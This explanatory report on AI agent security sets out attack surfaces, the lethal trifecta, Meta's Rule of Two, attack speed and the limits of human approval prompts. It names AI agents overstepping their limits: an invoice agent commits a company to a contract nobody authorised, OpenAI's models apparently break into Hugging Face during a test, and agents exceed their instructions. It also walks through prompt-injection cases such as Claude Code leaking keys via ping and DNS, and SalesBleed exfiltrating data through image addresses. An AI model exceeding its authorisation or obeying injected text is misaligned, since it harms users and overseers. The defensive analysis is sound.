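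The three largest classes contain 63% of the attacks. More sources cover prompt injection than any other class, but attacks on tools come in more distinct forms. As Truong-Le and colleagues stress, these figures describe what researchers have written about. They don't show how often each attack happens or how much harm it does.

The total also depends heavily on judgement. Two people coded the sources independently and found 280 and 251 attacks. Only 164 of the 367 different attacks they found were on both lists. The coders chose the same class for 79% of the attacks that could be compared. The classes are therefore fairly stable, but another team could easily have reached a total well above or below 284.

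When an attack activates depends on its class. Of the 57 prompt injection attacks, 52 activate as soon as the agent processes the content, while 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks activate only when the agent looks up the poisoned entry. Among the tool attacks, 53 of 70 activate when the agent selects or calls a tool. The most common combination overall, with 33 attacks, is an insertion in a tool's description that activates at this point. All 19 backdoors activate only on a trigger, but this is partly true by definition.

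### OWASP's list of ten risks

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its list of the main risks to web applications, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. Its announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), declares that "the nature of security changed forever" once AI began taking actions. The descriptions below follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025). The right-hand column adds the closest older problem for comparison.

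| OWASP entry | What it covers | Closest older problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's aims or decisions | Fraudsters deceiving an employee |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Confused deputy |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses or leaks access it has inherited | Stolen or overly broad credentials |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plugin or prompt | Malicious software packages |
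| Unexpected code execution | The agent produces or runs unsafe code | Command injection |
| Memory and context poisoning | Stored content distorts later behaviour | Stored cross-site scripting |
| Insecure communication between agents | Attackers forge or alter messages | Unauthenticated network messages |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Chain-reaction outages |
| Exploitation of human trust | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Phishing |
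| Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts maliciously | Malicious insider |

OWASP's list and the review both cover memory, supply chains, code execution and communication between agents. Truong-Le and colleagues sort attacks by mechanism, whereas OWASP's entries also include routes of entry and consequences, so one attack can belong to several entries. SpAIware, for example, is both a goal hijack and a case of memory poisoning. Two of the entries, cascading failures and rogue agents, may not involve an attacker. The list is useful for checking a security plan for obvious gaps, but it doesn't show that there are ten new kinds of attack.

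### Two older attacks that also began with stored text

A delay between insertion and activation isn't new. In stored cross-site scripting, the attacker's comment can sit in a website's database for months until a visitor opens the page. The 2007 measure by Manadhata and colleagues includes stored data in the attack surface because an attacker can write to a file that the system reads later. Still, a developer can search the code for the places where a page prints stored text without encoding it, and correct each one.

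Log4Shell is stronger evidence against the idea that agents are unique. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed this flaw in Log4j, a library that a vast number of Java programs used to write logs. If a log message contained a certain kind of expression, Log4j replaced it with a value it looked up, if necessary on another server. An attacker could write an expression that pointed to their own server and make vulnerable systems load and run code from it.

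Attackers therefore only had to get the expression into something a program would log. They put it in usernames, in the text a browser sends to identify itself, and in chat messages in the game Minecraft. They didn't need to know which program would log it, which could be a system deep inside a company's network that processed the text later. Ordinary text that a program was only supposed to record gave an outsider control of the machine, so vulnerability to harmless-looking text doesn't by itself distinguish agents from traditional applications.

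But Log4j didn't need this feature to write logs. Within days, its developers released a version that no longer looked up expressions in log messages. This fixed the flaw completely, though some programs remained vulnerable for years because nobody updated them. An agent can't drop the equivalent feature, because its job requires it to act on what it reads. Log4Shell also required an expression that Log4j could recognise, whereas an instruction to an agent can be any sentence in any language.

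### A surface that changes while the agent runs

A second difference concerns what a defender can know in advance. Manadhata and colleagues found the direct entry points of mail servers largely automatically, by searching the source code for standard functions that read data. The same method could find an agent's function for opening web pages. It could not determine which pages the agent will open, because the model decides that during the task. If t is the number of steps the agent has taken, its attack surface is closer to

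⟨M, C, I(t)⟩

where I(t) is the outside data that the agent has read by step t or is about to read. What the agent has read so far influences what it reads next, so a malicious page can lead it to others. M and C can change too if the agent can install tools or edit its own settings. The file that Forever Security found in the Downloads folder made the agent rewrite its own configuration.

Web browsers are the closest precedent, because a web page can load scripts from other sites while it is open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a browser knows the address each script came from and can confine outside content to a restricted frame, and that current agents lack both protections. The website's owner also decides which scripts the page includes. But users often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest along the way, so an agent may use sources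 that no one has approved.

The size of this difference depends on the agent. If a developer fixes the order of steps and allows only a short list of sources, the attack surface is almost as predictable as that of a traditional application, although outsiders may still be able to write to those sources. If the agent can browse freely, any public web page could become part of its attack surface. The mail assistant is in between, because its developer knows that all outside mail will arrive through one mailbox but can't know who will write or what they will say.

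### Ordinary flaws in agent software

The software around the model also has the kinds of flaws found in traditional applications. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks that let an attacker run code remotely. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. A backdoor in an extension is a traditional supply-chain attack and works whether or not the model follows anyone's instructions.

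MCP Toolbox, Google's software for connecting agents to databases, had two such flaws in 2026. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* describes a missing check on where connections come from. Without that check, a malicious website could use DNS rebinding, which makes a visitor's browser send requests to a server the website shouldn't be able to reach. Google added an option to restrict the permitted hosts but left it unrestricted by default, with a warning, so that existing installations would keep working.

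The other flaw, CVE-2026-14540, is an old programming mistake that can be reached in a new way. Google's CVE Program advisory, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), classifies it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. MCP Toolbox lets an agent request data from a web service and fill in part of the address. An attacker can supply an address that makes the service redirect the request elsewhere. Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 followed the redirect without checking where it led, even to internal systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly.

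Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 31 July. According to the advisory, the harmful address can come directly from an attacker or from a malicious prompt, so a prompt injection could supply it through the agent. But the vulnerability itself is in ordinary code, and a correct check on redirects blocks the forged request even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

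## How much damage a hijacked agent can do

SQL injection in the search form gives an attacker the customer database, because the form's only job is to query it. Someone who hijacks the mail assistant can use that database, the mailbox and outgoing mail together. The claimed difference is that the worst case for an agent depends on its capability set, meaning everything it can do through its tools, credentials and permissions, rather than on the function of the component that let the attacker in. For example, the assistant's mail-reading tool can't look up customers or send anything, but a message that arrives through it can lead to the theft of the whole customer table.

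David C puts the same claim into practical terms by advising designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. They can then estimate the possible damage without considering the model.

Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, goes much further and describes a "Turing-complete blast radius". A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, and the blast radius is how far the damage from a successful attack extends. Mostafavi argues that command lines, file access and cloud connections make this radius grow exponentially, and that compromising an agent leads directly to the takeover of the machine it runs on. That may be true of an agent that runs commands without a sandbox, but the mail assistant can't run commands. Even a program that can carry out any computation can't leak data if it has no way to send it out. Mostafavi also compares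 agents with a chatbot that only produces text, which shows how much tools add to the damage but not that agents are more dangerous than other software with the same access.

### Combining tools

The capability set is larger than a list of tools suggests, because one action can make another possible. A designer can work it out in three steps:

1. List what each tool can do by itself, with the credentials it uses.
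2. Add everything that the results of those actions make possible.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. Even if the assistant has no connection to the user's cloud storage or online shops, an attacker who receives those messages can get into any account whose password can be reset by email, so the capability set should include those accounts too.

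For theft of data, the simplest combination is a private source and a way out:

leak paths = private sources × outward channels

Suppose the company extends the mail assistant to have five private sources (the customer table, the mailbox, the calendar, shared documents and stored memory) and four outward channels (mail, calendar invitations, web requests and posts in a chat service). If the agent can send data from any source through any channel, it has 5 × 4 = 20 possible leak paths. Each new channel adds five more, even if it comes from a seemingly minor feature such as displaying images in the assistant's replies. If the company blocks three of the original four channels, data from all five sources can still leak through the fourth.

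Ordinary office software might read from the same sources and send through the same channels as an agent, but it makes only the transfers its programmers wrote. If they wrote six, an attacker who can't run their own code can abuse at most six, and a new channel doesn't add another until somebody writes code to use it. In an agent, the model connects sources to channels while it works.

The count doesn't measure risk, because it gives a leaked calendar the same weight as a leaked customer table and includes channels that may reach only colleagues. It also leaves out damage that requires no leak. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration of such damage by Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity. He showed how planted records could get Einstein, an assistant from the customer-records software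 maker Salesforce, to reroute a company's customer contacts through an attacker's domains.

Still, most known cases involve leaks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real-world attacks on agents, and in every one, sensitive information could flow somewhere it should not have gone.

### The lethal trifecta

A leak path is useful to an outsider only if the outsider can get text to the agent. Willison calls the full combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. Adding the untrusted inputs to the formula gives

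attack routes = untrusted inputs × private sources × outward channels

With two untrusted inputs, the example agent has 40 routes. If any of the three numbers is zero, it has none, even if an attacker can easily mislead the model. The trifecta is therefore useful to a designer who doesn't trust the model, because applying it only requires knowing what is connected to what.

In practice, outward channels are the hardest part of the trifecta to eliminate. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link that the agent shows the user to click. A single tool can also supply the whole trifecta. GitHub's MCP server could read public problem reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private code.

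By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 products and features with this kind of weakness, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out. These fixes don't protect users who connect tools from several suppliers through MCP, because each product may be reasonable on its own but nobody has examined the combination.

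### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta developed a design rule from Willison's idea and a similar policy for the Chromium browser. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three at once should not operate on its own. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary mail assistant that a spam message tells to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. Giving up any one of the properties stops the theft:

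| Properties kept | Restriction on Email-Bot | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It processes mail only from trusted senders | The attacker's text never enters the context |
| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data | There is nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The data can't get out |

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions such as deleting files or placing orders. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison, writing as simonw, still objected that Meta treats A and C together as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private. For example, if an agent edits a public website in response to visitors' comments, a visitor might get it to delete pages.

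Counting the website as a "sensitive system" would give the agent property B as well, but by that standard almost anything an agent could damage is sensitive, and nearly every agent that reads outside content and acts on it would break the rule. Meta partly anticipates this problem by saying the rule is meant only to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves a warning without reading it.

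Meta's rule applies within a session, so an agent may browse the internet first and then switch permanently to internal systems, provided that it can no longer communicate externally. An agent that needs all three properties can also start a new session with a fresh context, but this works only if no untrusted text carries over. In the SpAIware attack, ChatGPT's memory carried the attacker's instruction into every new conversation.

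### Remote code execution and the Capital One breach

Some traditional attacks also do damage unrelated to the flawed component's function. With remote code execution, an attacker runs their own program inside somebody else's process and can do whatever that process is allowed to do. Log4j writes logs, but attackers who exploited it could read files, use stored passwords and contact other machines.

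An attacker doesn't always need to run code. In 2019, an intruder stole data from the American bank Capital One in three steps:

1. The intruder found a misconfigured firewall in front of the bank's web applications, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Through server-side request forgery, the intruder got it to send a request to an internal Amazon service that issues temporary credentials.
2. The service returned credentials for the firewall's role, which is a named set of permissions.
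3. The role could list and read the bank's stored files, so the intruder used the credentials to copy them.

The files contained data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, mostly from credit card applications. They included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers. A firewall filters traffic and doesn't need to read credit card applications, so someone who knew only its function would expect a much smaller loss. The permissions of the firewall's role determined the damage, just as an agent's capability set determines how much damage it can do when hijacked.

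An attacker who can run code in a conventional program can do at least as much damage as one who hijacks an agent with the same credentials, and often more. For example, a hijacked mail assistant can use the customer database only through its lookup tool, which might return one customer at a time. An attacker who runs code in the tool's process can take the database password and send any query the account allows. The two attacks give an attacker nearly the same access only when the agent has a tool that runs commands without restriction.

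An attacker usually needs a serious flaw in a conventional program's code or configuration to gain all of its permissions, and lesser flaws expose only some of them. A prompt injection needs no such flaw and can give the attacker access to all of an agent's tools at once. The attacker may not need to know how the company stores its data, because the model can find the right table to search.

### Broad access on purpose

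Capital One could have taken away the firewall's right to read those files without losing anything. Taking away the mail assistant's rights to look up customers and answer their mail would make it safe but useless, because the company bought it to do those jobs.

A traditional developer can say in advance which permissions a program needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of Android apps, which usually perform a fixed set of tasks, so the developer can choose permissions from a list and ask the user to approve them. But an agent's user describes a task in ordinary language and may change it along the way. The right permissions depend on that description, and no one yet has a reliable way to derive them from it. Developers who want an agent to handle whatever comes up therefore tend to give it enough access for every task they can imagine.

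OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) shows why checking each permission separately isn't enough. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. Conventional payment software would have stopped because no rule covered the case. No attacker is involved here, but one could use the same gap between what the separate permissions allow and what the company wants.

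Companies also deliberately give broad access to employees, backup systems and programs that connect one service to another. In late 2025, a compromise of integrations from the software company Gainsight put the data of many Salesforce customers at risk, as Antipov (2026) recalls in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*. Agents' access differs from theirs in degree, and the difference is largest for agents that combine many services and take instructions on any subject.

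### How Claude Code leaked keys

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer and can execute commands there. Anthropic required the developer's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers. The list of commands that needed no approval included ping, which checks whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could use it:

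1. The attacker hides instructions in a code file, and Claude Code reads the file during its work.
2. The instructions make the agent open a settings file that contains API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access online services.
3. The agent runs ping on an internet name that has the stolen data built into it.
4. Before ping can contact a computer by name, it has to ask the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), for the address. That question travels to a server the attacker controls and delivers the data.

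Whoever approved ping presumably did so because its purpose is harmless. They overlooked that it could also send data out, which created a leak path from every file the agent could read. The paper identifies two failures: Claude Code could always run all its commands with any arguments, which it didn't need, and nothing stopped secrets from going to an unknown domain.

The leak was limited to files the agent could open, and a name lookup carries little data. But keys are short enough to fit, and an attacker who has them can keep using them from their own computer after the developer has closed Claude Code. The damage then depends on what the keys give access to.

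### The Agentforce flaws of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Zenity's researchers disclosed a set of flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and named them SalesBleed. The attacker began by entering instructions in a public web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce stores each enquiry as a "lead", a record about a potential customer. The instructions took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce to process the new lead.

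The agent then treated the attacker's text as part of its task. In Zenity's test system, the agent could read existing customers' accounts as well as leads, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). It put company names and deal sizes into an image's address, and the employee's browser sent them to the attacker when it tried to load the image. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and the attacker never logged in to Salesforce.

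Salesforce's Trusted URLs control was supposed to block addresses at unapproved domains, but the researchers could bypass it because it mishandled some kinds of domain and certain special characters. Antipov adds that Agentforce could show the employee a message that a security policy had blocked the content when the data had already been sent out.

The chat service Slack provided a second way to get data out, because it automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message. The agent could also reply in Slack discussions without asking the employee first or showing who had started the action, so an outsider could use it to send the employee's colleagues phishing messages that appeared to come from the company's own agent.

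Zenity chose company names and deal sizes only for the demonstration. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes Zenity's report as saying that the injection "could have asked for anything" that the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. The possible damage therefore depended on what the tool could reach. Antipov reports that the agent could read only records the employee was entitled to see, so the same malicious lead would do more harm if a sales director opened it than if a trainee did.

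Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, and by 21 September Zenity had confirmed that the remaining fixes worked, including a requirement that users approve Slack posts. 三村 found no entry for SalesBleed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and no public evidence that criminals had used it.

A year earlier, the security company Noma had reported ForcedLeak, an Agentforce attack that used the same type of web form and also sent data out through an image. Willison called ForcedLeak a classic case of the lethal trifecta. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce's fix stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. SalesBleed got past that type of control, and the other two parts of the trifecta were still in place.

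Microsoft has this problem too. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that in April Capsule Security found flaws in both Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that attackers could exploit through public forms. On 3 December, a year after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, without the user clicking anything.

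### Worst-case and expected damage

The capability set determines the most that a hijacked agent could do, which may be far more than it will do. The model may ignore the injected instruction or carry it out badly. A permission check may stop it halfway. Expected damage takes account of this by weighting each possible outcome by its probability:

expected damage = sum of (probability of outcome × harm of outcome)

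Suppose the customer table has 10,000 records, the model follows the instructions in a malicious email 1% of the time, and half of those attempts fail at a later step. Each email then has a 0.5% chance of stealing the table, so the expected loss per email is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 records. On average, one email in 200 steals all 10,000 records and the rest steal none.

A more robust model lowers the expected loss but leaves the worst case at 10,000 records. Removing the agent's access to half the table reduces both. The expected loss helps a company compare an agent's risks with its benefits when mistakes are small and reversible. For a leak of medical records, the worst case is more useful because nobody can undo the disclosure. The probabilities behind the expected loss also come from tests, and a better attacker may succeed more often than those tests suggest.

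OpenAI distinguishes three quantities that people often treat as one. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the company's controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

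If an employee must approve each message the mail assistant sends, the assistant can still read the entire customer table, but it can't steal the data by mail on its own. OpenAI warns that such an approval doesn't undo what the assistant has already read or block other permitted ways of sending data out. In SalesBleed, for example, the browser sent the data when it loaded an image, so no one had to approve a message.

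The capability set is a reliable upper limit on damage only if the designer has found everything that belongs in it. Anthropic's developers overlooked ping as a way to send data, and Salesforce's assumed that image addresses were blocked. An ordinary flaw in a tool can also extend the set, as when a redirect flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox exposed internal systems. The limit doesn't cover what deceived people or other agents do. A colleague who believes a phishing message from the company's agent may hand over access that the agent never had, and other agents that act on its output can add to the damage in the same way.

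Nobody has enough data to estimate expected damage well. Zenity and the other researchers behind these cases showed what an attacker could take, while the Capital One intruder actually stole data.

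## How fast attacks on agents run

Malicious input can make an agent leak data or compromise cloud systems "at machine speed", according to Mostafavi. That phrase could refer to any of four times:

- Planting to activation is how long the attacker's text waits before it makes the agent act.
- Activation to first harm is how long the hijacked agent takes to do something damaging.
- The time between successive actions sets the pace of the rest of the attack.
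- First harm to containment is how long the victim takes to notice the attack and stop it.

### The search form and the mail assistant

The table gives rough figures for the two example systems, assuming that the attacker uses a script against the search form and that each cycle of the mail assistant's loop takes about ten seconds.

| Time | Search form | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planting to activation | None | Minutes to days |
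| Activation to first harm | About a second | About 20 seconds |
| Between successive actions | A fraction of a second | About 10 seconds |
| First harm to containment | Minutes to months | Minutes to months |

The SQL injection takes effect at once, but the malicious email takes effect only when an employee asks the assistant to process the mail. The outsider can't choose that moment, and the company could use the delay to find and delete the message. If the company sets the assistant to process every message on arrival, the delay shrinks to seconds. Even then, the assistant needs one cycle to look up the customers and another to send their data.

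The older attack is therefore faster on the first three measures. The fourth depends mainly on how well the company monitors its systems, although an agent's logs can be harder to interpret.

### The Slammer worm

Traditional attacks were spreading faster than human defenders could respond long before AI agents existed. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine without help, began to spread on 25 January 2003. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server, for which Microsoft had released a patch the year before. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total.

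The worm spread so fast because it was so simple. All of it fitted into one 404-byte packet, which an infected machine sent to one random address after another without waiting for replies. Early in the outbreak, the average infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each target and wait for a response, and the number of machines it had infected doubled only every 37 minutes.

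Like Code Red, an agent has to wait between steps, first for the model's output and then for the tool's result. A machine infected with Slammer sent about 40,000 packets in the ten seconds that the mail assistant needs for one cycle. Attacks that simply repeat a request are still much faster than any agent. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who abused companies' access to language models, in one case by sending nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second.

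Many network operators began filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

### Choosing the next step

Slammer spread without anyone making decisions along the way, because the same packet worked on every vulnerable machine. But an intruder stealing data from an unfamiliar company doesn't know at first where the valuable files are or which accounts can open them, and has to look around, read the results and choose what to try next. CrowdStrike uses the term "hands-on-keyboard" for intrusions in which people carry out these steps manually. Scripts speed up the individual steps, but a script that hits an error its author didn't foresee usually stops until a person changes it.

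In a hijacked agent, the model does this person's work. Suppose the mail assistant's lookup tool rejects a request because it accepts only customer numbers. The error message goes into the context, and the model may respond by searching the mailbox for customer numbers and trying again. The outsider doesn't have to see the error or be present.

Whether agents make attacks faster therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. A script is much faster against the search form, where a single request returns the whole table. Against a system nobody has studied, a person would have to keep revising the script, and an agent eliminates the wait for that person. Agents also remove a limit on scale, because a human intruder can pay attention to only a few victims at once, but if one web page hijacks ten agents, each can adapt to its own surroundings at the same time.

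The agent also does this inside the victim's system, with access it already has. Some malware has started to use victims' AI tools in a similar way. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the intrusions that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, describes a password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT. It checks a machine for AI command-line tools and uses prepared prompts to make them search for configuration files. According to CrowdStrike (2026), attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025 to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

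Criminals have begun to use the method, but these cases don't show that it has become their main one. In QUIETVAULT's case, the attacker had already got a program onto the machine by other means. Kutscher adds that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

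### How quickly human intruders move

Security companies measure intruders' speed in several ways. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first entry and their first move to another machine. Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone detects them. Hand-off time is how long it takes a criminal group that breaks in to pass its access to another group, which carries out the theft or extortion.

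| Measure, 2025 | Time | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, average for criminal groups | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Breakout time, fastest case | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Entry to start of data theft, one fast case | Within 4 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Entry to hand-off, median | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| Dwell time, median | 14 days | Mandiant |
| Dwell time, median for espionage | 122 days | Mandiant |

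The median hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection, leaving nothing to arrange afterwards. The 22 seconds therefore don't measure how fast anyone makes decisions. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent also gains speed by doing the slow work beforehand.

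Breakout time is a better measure of how fast people make decisions, but the 29-minute average includes intruders who had help from a model. CrowdStrike calculates that intruders moved 65% faster than in 2024 and attributes this partly to AI.

The mail assistant's 20 seconds is better compared with an attack through a stolen employee account than with breakout time, because the assistant already has access to the customer table and doesn't need to move to another machine. CrowdStrike's August report describes a criminal group that tricked employees by phone and, in one case, went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. If the estimate of 20 seconds is about right, a hijacked agent could be about ten times faster than that group.

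This difference in speed matters more when the defender can respond quickly. A company that can respond within two minutes might stop the phone fraudsters but not the hijacked assistant, while one that takes 14 days to notice an intruder will lose the data to either attack.

### How many actions fit before containment

The number of steps an attack can take before someone stops it is

actions before containment = actions per minute × minutes until containment

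A July 2026 incident at the AI platform Hugging Face gives a measured rate for agents working over several days. OpenAI's own models broke into the platform during an internal test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says "no human directed" their actions. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or about 2.7 a minute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already reported more than 17,000 recorded events.

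The table applies this rate and two others to detection times of 15 minutes and 3 hours, assuming that containment follows at once.

| Source of the rate | Actions per minute | In 15 minutes | In 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, average | 2.7 | 41 | 490 |
| Mail assistant, one action every 10 seconds | 6 | 90 | 1,080 |
| Flood of model requests | 100,000 | 1.5 million | 18 million |

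Fifteen minutes is a hard target to meet. Hugging Face now aims to alert a responder within minutes of a serious warning on any day of the week, but the responder still has to work out what is happening. At 2.7 actions a minute, an attack would add up to about 55,000 actions over Mandiant's median of 14 days.

The average from the incident is only a rough guide. It doesn't show bursts and pauses, and it reflects the combined work of many agents rather than the speed of one. Most of the actions also failed (Fortune, 2026), but a failed action sets an agent back very little. In its account, Hugging Face stresses how many paths such agents can test and how quickly they can replace one that fails.

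How much each action can do matters as much as how fast the agent acts. Suppose the mail assistant's lookup tool returns one customer record at a time. At 2.7 lookups a minute, and ignoring the time needed to send the results, an attacker gets 41 records in 15 minutes and 490 in three hours. Copying all 10,000 would take about two and a half days, so detecting the attack at either point would prevent most of the loss. If the tool returns the whole table at once, the attack is over after one lookup and one message, and an alarm after 15 minutes is too late.

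### Human approval as a brake

A company can slow down a hijacked agent by requiring a person to approve certain actions. If an employee has to approve every message the mail assistant sends, the time from activation to first harm is at least as long as the employee takes to respond, so an attack that starts at night can't do harm until morning.

Requiring a person to approve each action also slows legitimate work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents mishandle files, says that users who want to approve every action may face hundreds of prompts in a session. If 200 prompts each hold up the agent for 15 seconds, the total delay is 50 minutes, and much longer if the user is busy with something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users who replaced these prompts with an automated check completed about 25%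 more pull requests, though those users may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Frequent prompts also make people less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic wrote that article and 97% by August 2026. These percentages alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

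Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

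Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. But developers on real projects face pressures that the testers did not. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which studied developers working with coding agents, still only hypothesizes that review weakens as requests accumulate. Anthropic's experiment is direct evidence for that hypothesis.

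Many users have turned off the permission prompts that could slow an attack. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts disabled, and that 62% of users have at some point disabled them or told the program not to ask again about commands. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users gave it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. Users who watch and interrupt the agent can stop an attack that takes several minutes, but they are much less likely to stop one that takes 20 seconds.

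### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person may be unable to judge an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

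These reports concern accidents, and an attacker can make the problem worse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose an employee sees a request to send an attachment to an outside company. To recognise an attack, the employee would have to know that an incoming email prompted the request and that the attachment contains other people's records. The paper also cites research from 2026 which found that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

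When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. This suggests that people read a request more closely when it is rarer and includes more detail about what the agent intends to do. It doesn't show that they would spot an attack, because they may reject plans mostly when they want the work done differently.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and can keep up with the agent. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems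 themselves.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A slow response matters less if the company can reverse what the agent did. Anthropic's automated check therefore focuses on actions such as overwriting a project's shared history, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending internal data outside. It lets the agent edit files within a project without review, because version control records each change for developers to inspect later.

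A bad draft from the mail assistant is harmless until someone sends it. The company can reverse a wrong entry in a customer's record if the database keeps earlier versions, but it can't take back a message that has reached an outsider or a password that has been disclosed. It can change the password, but it can't retrieve anything the attacker copied before then.

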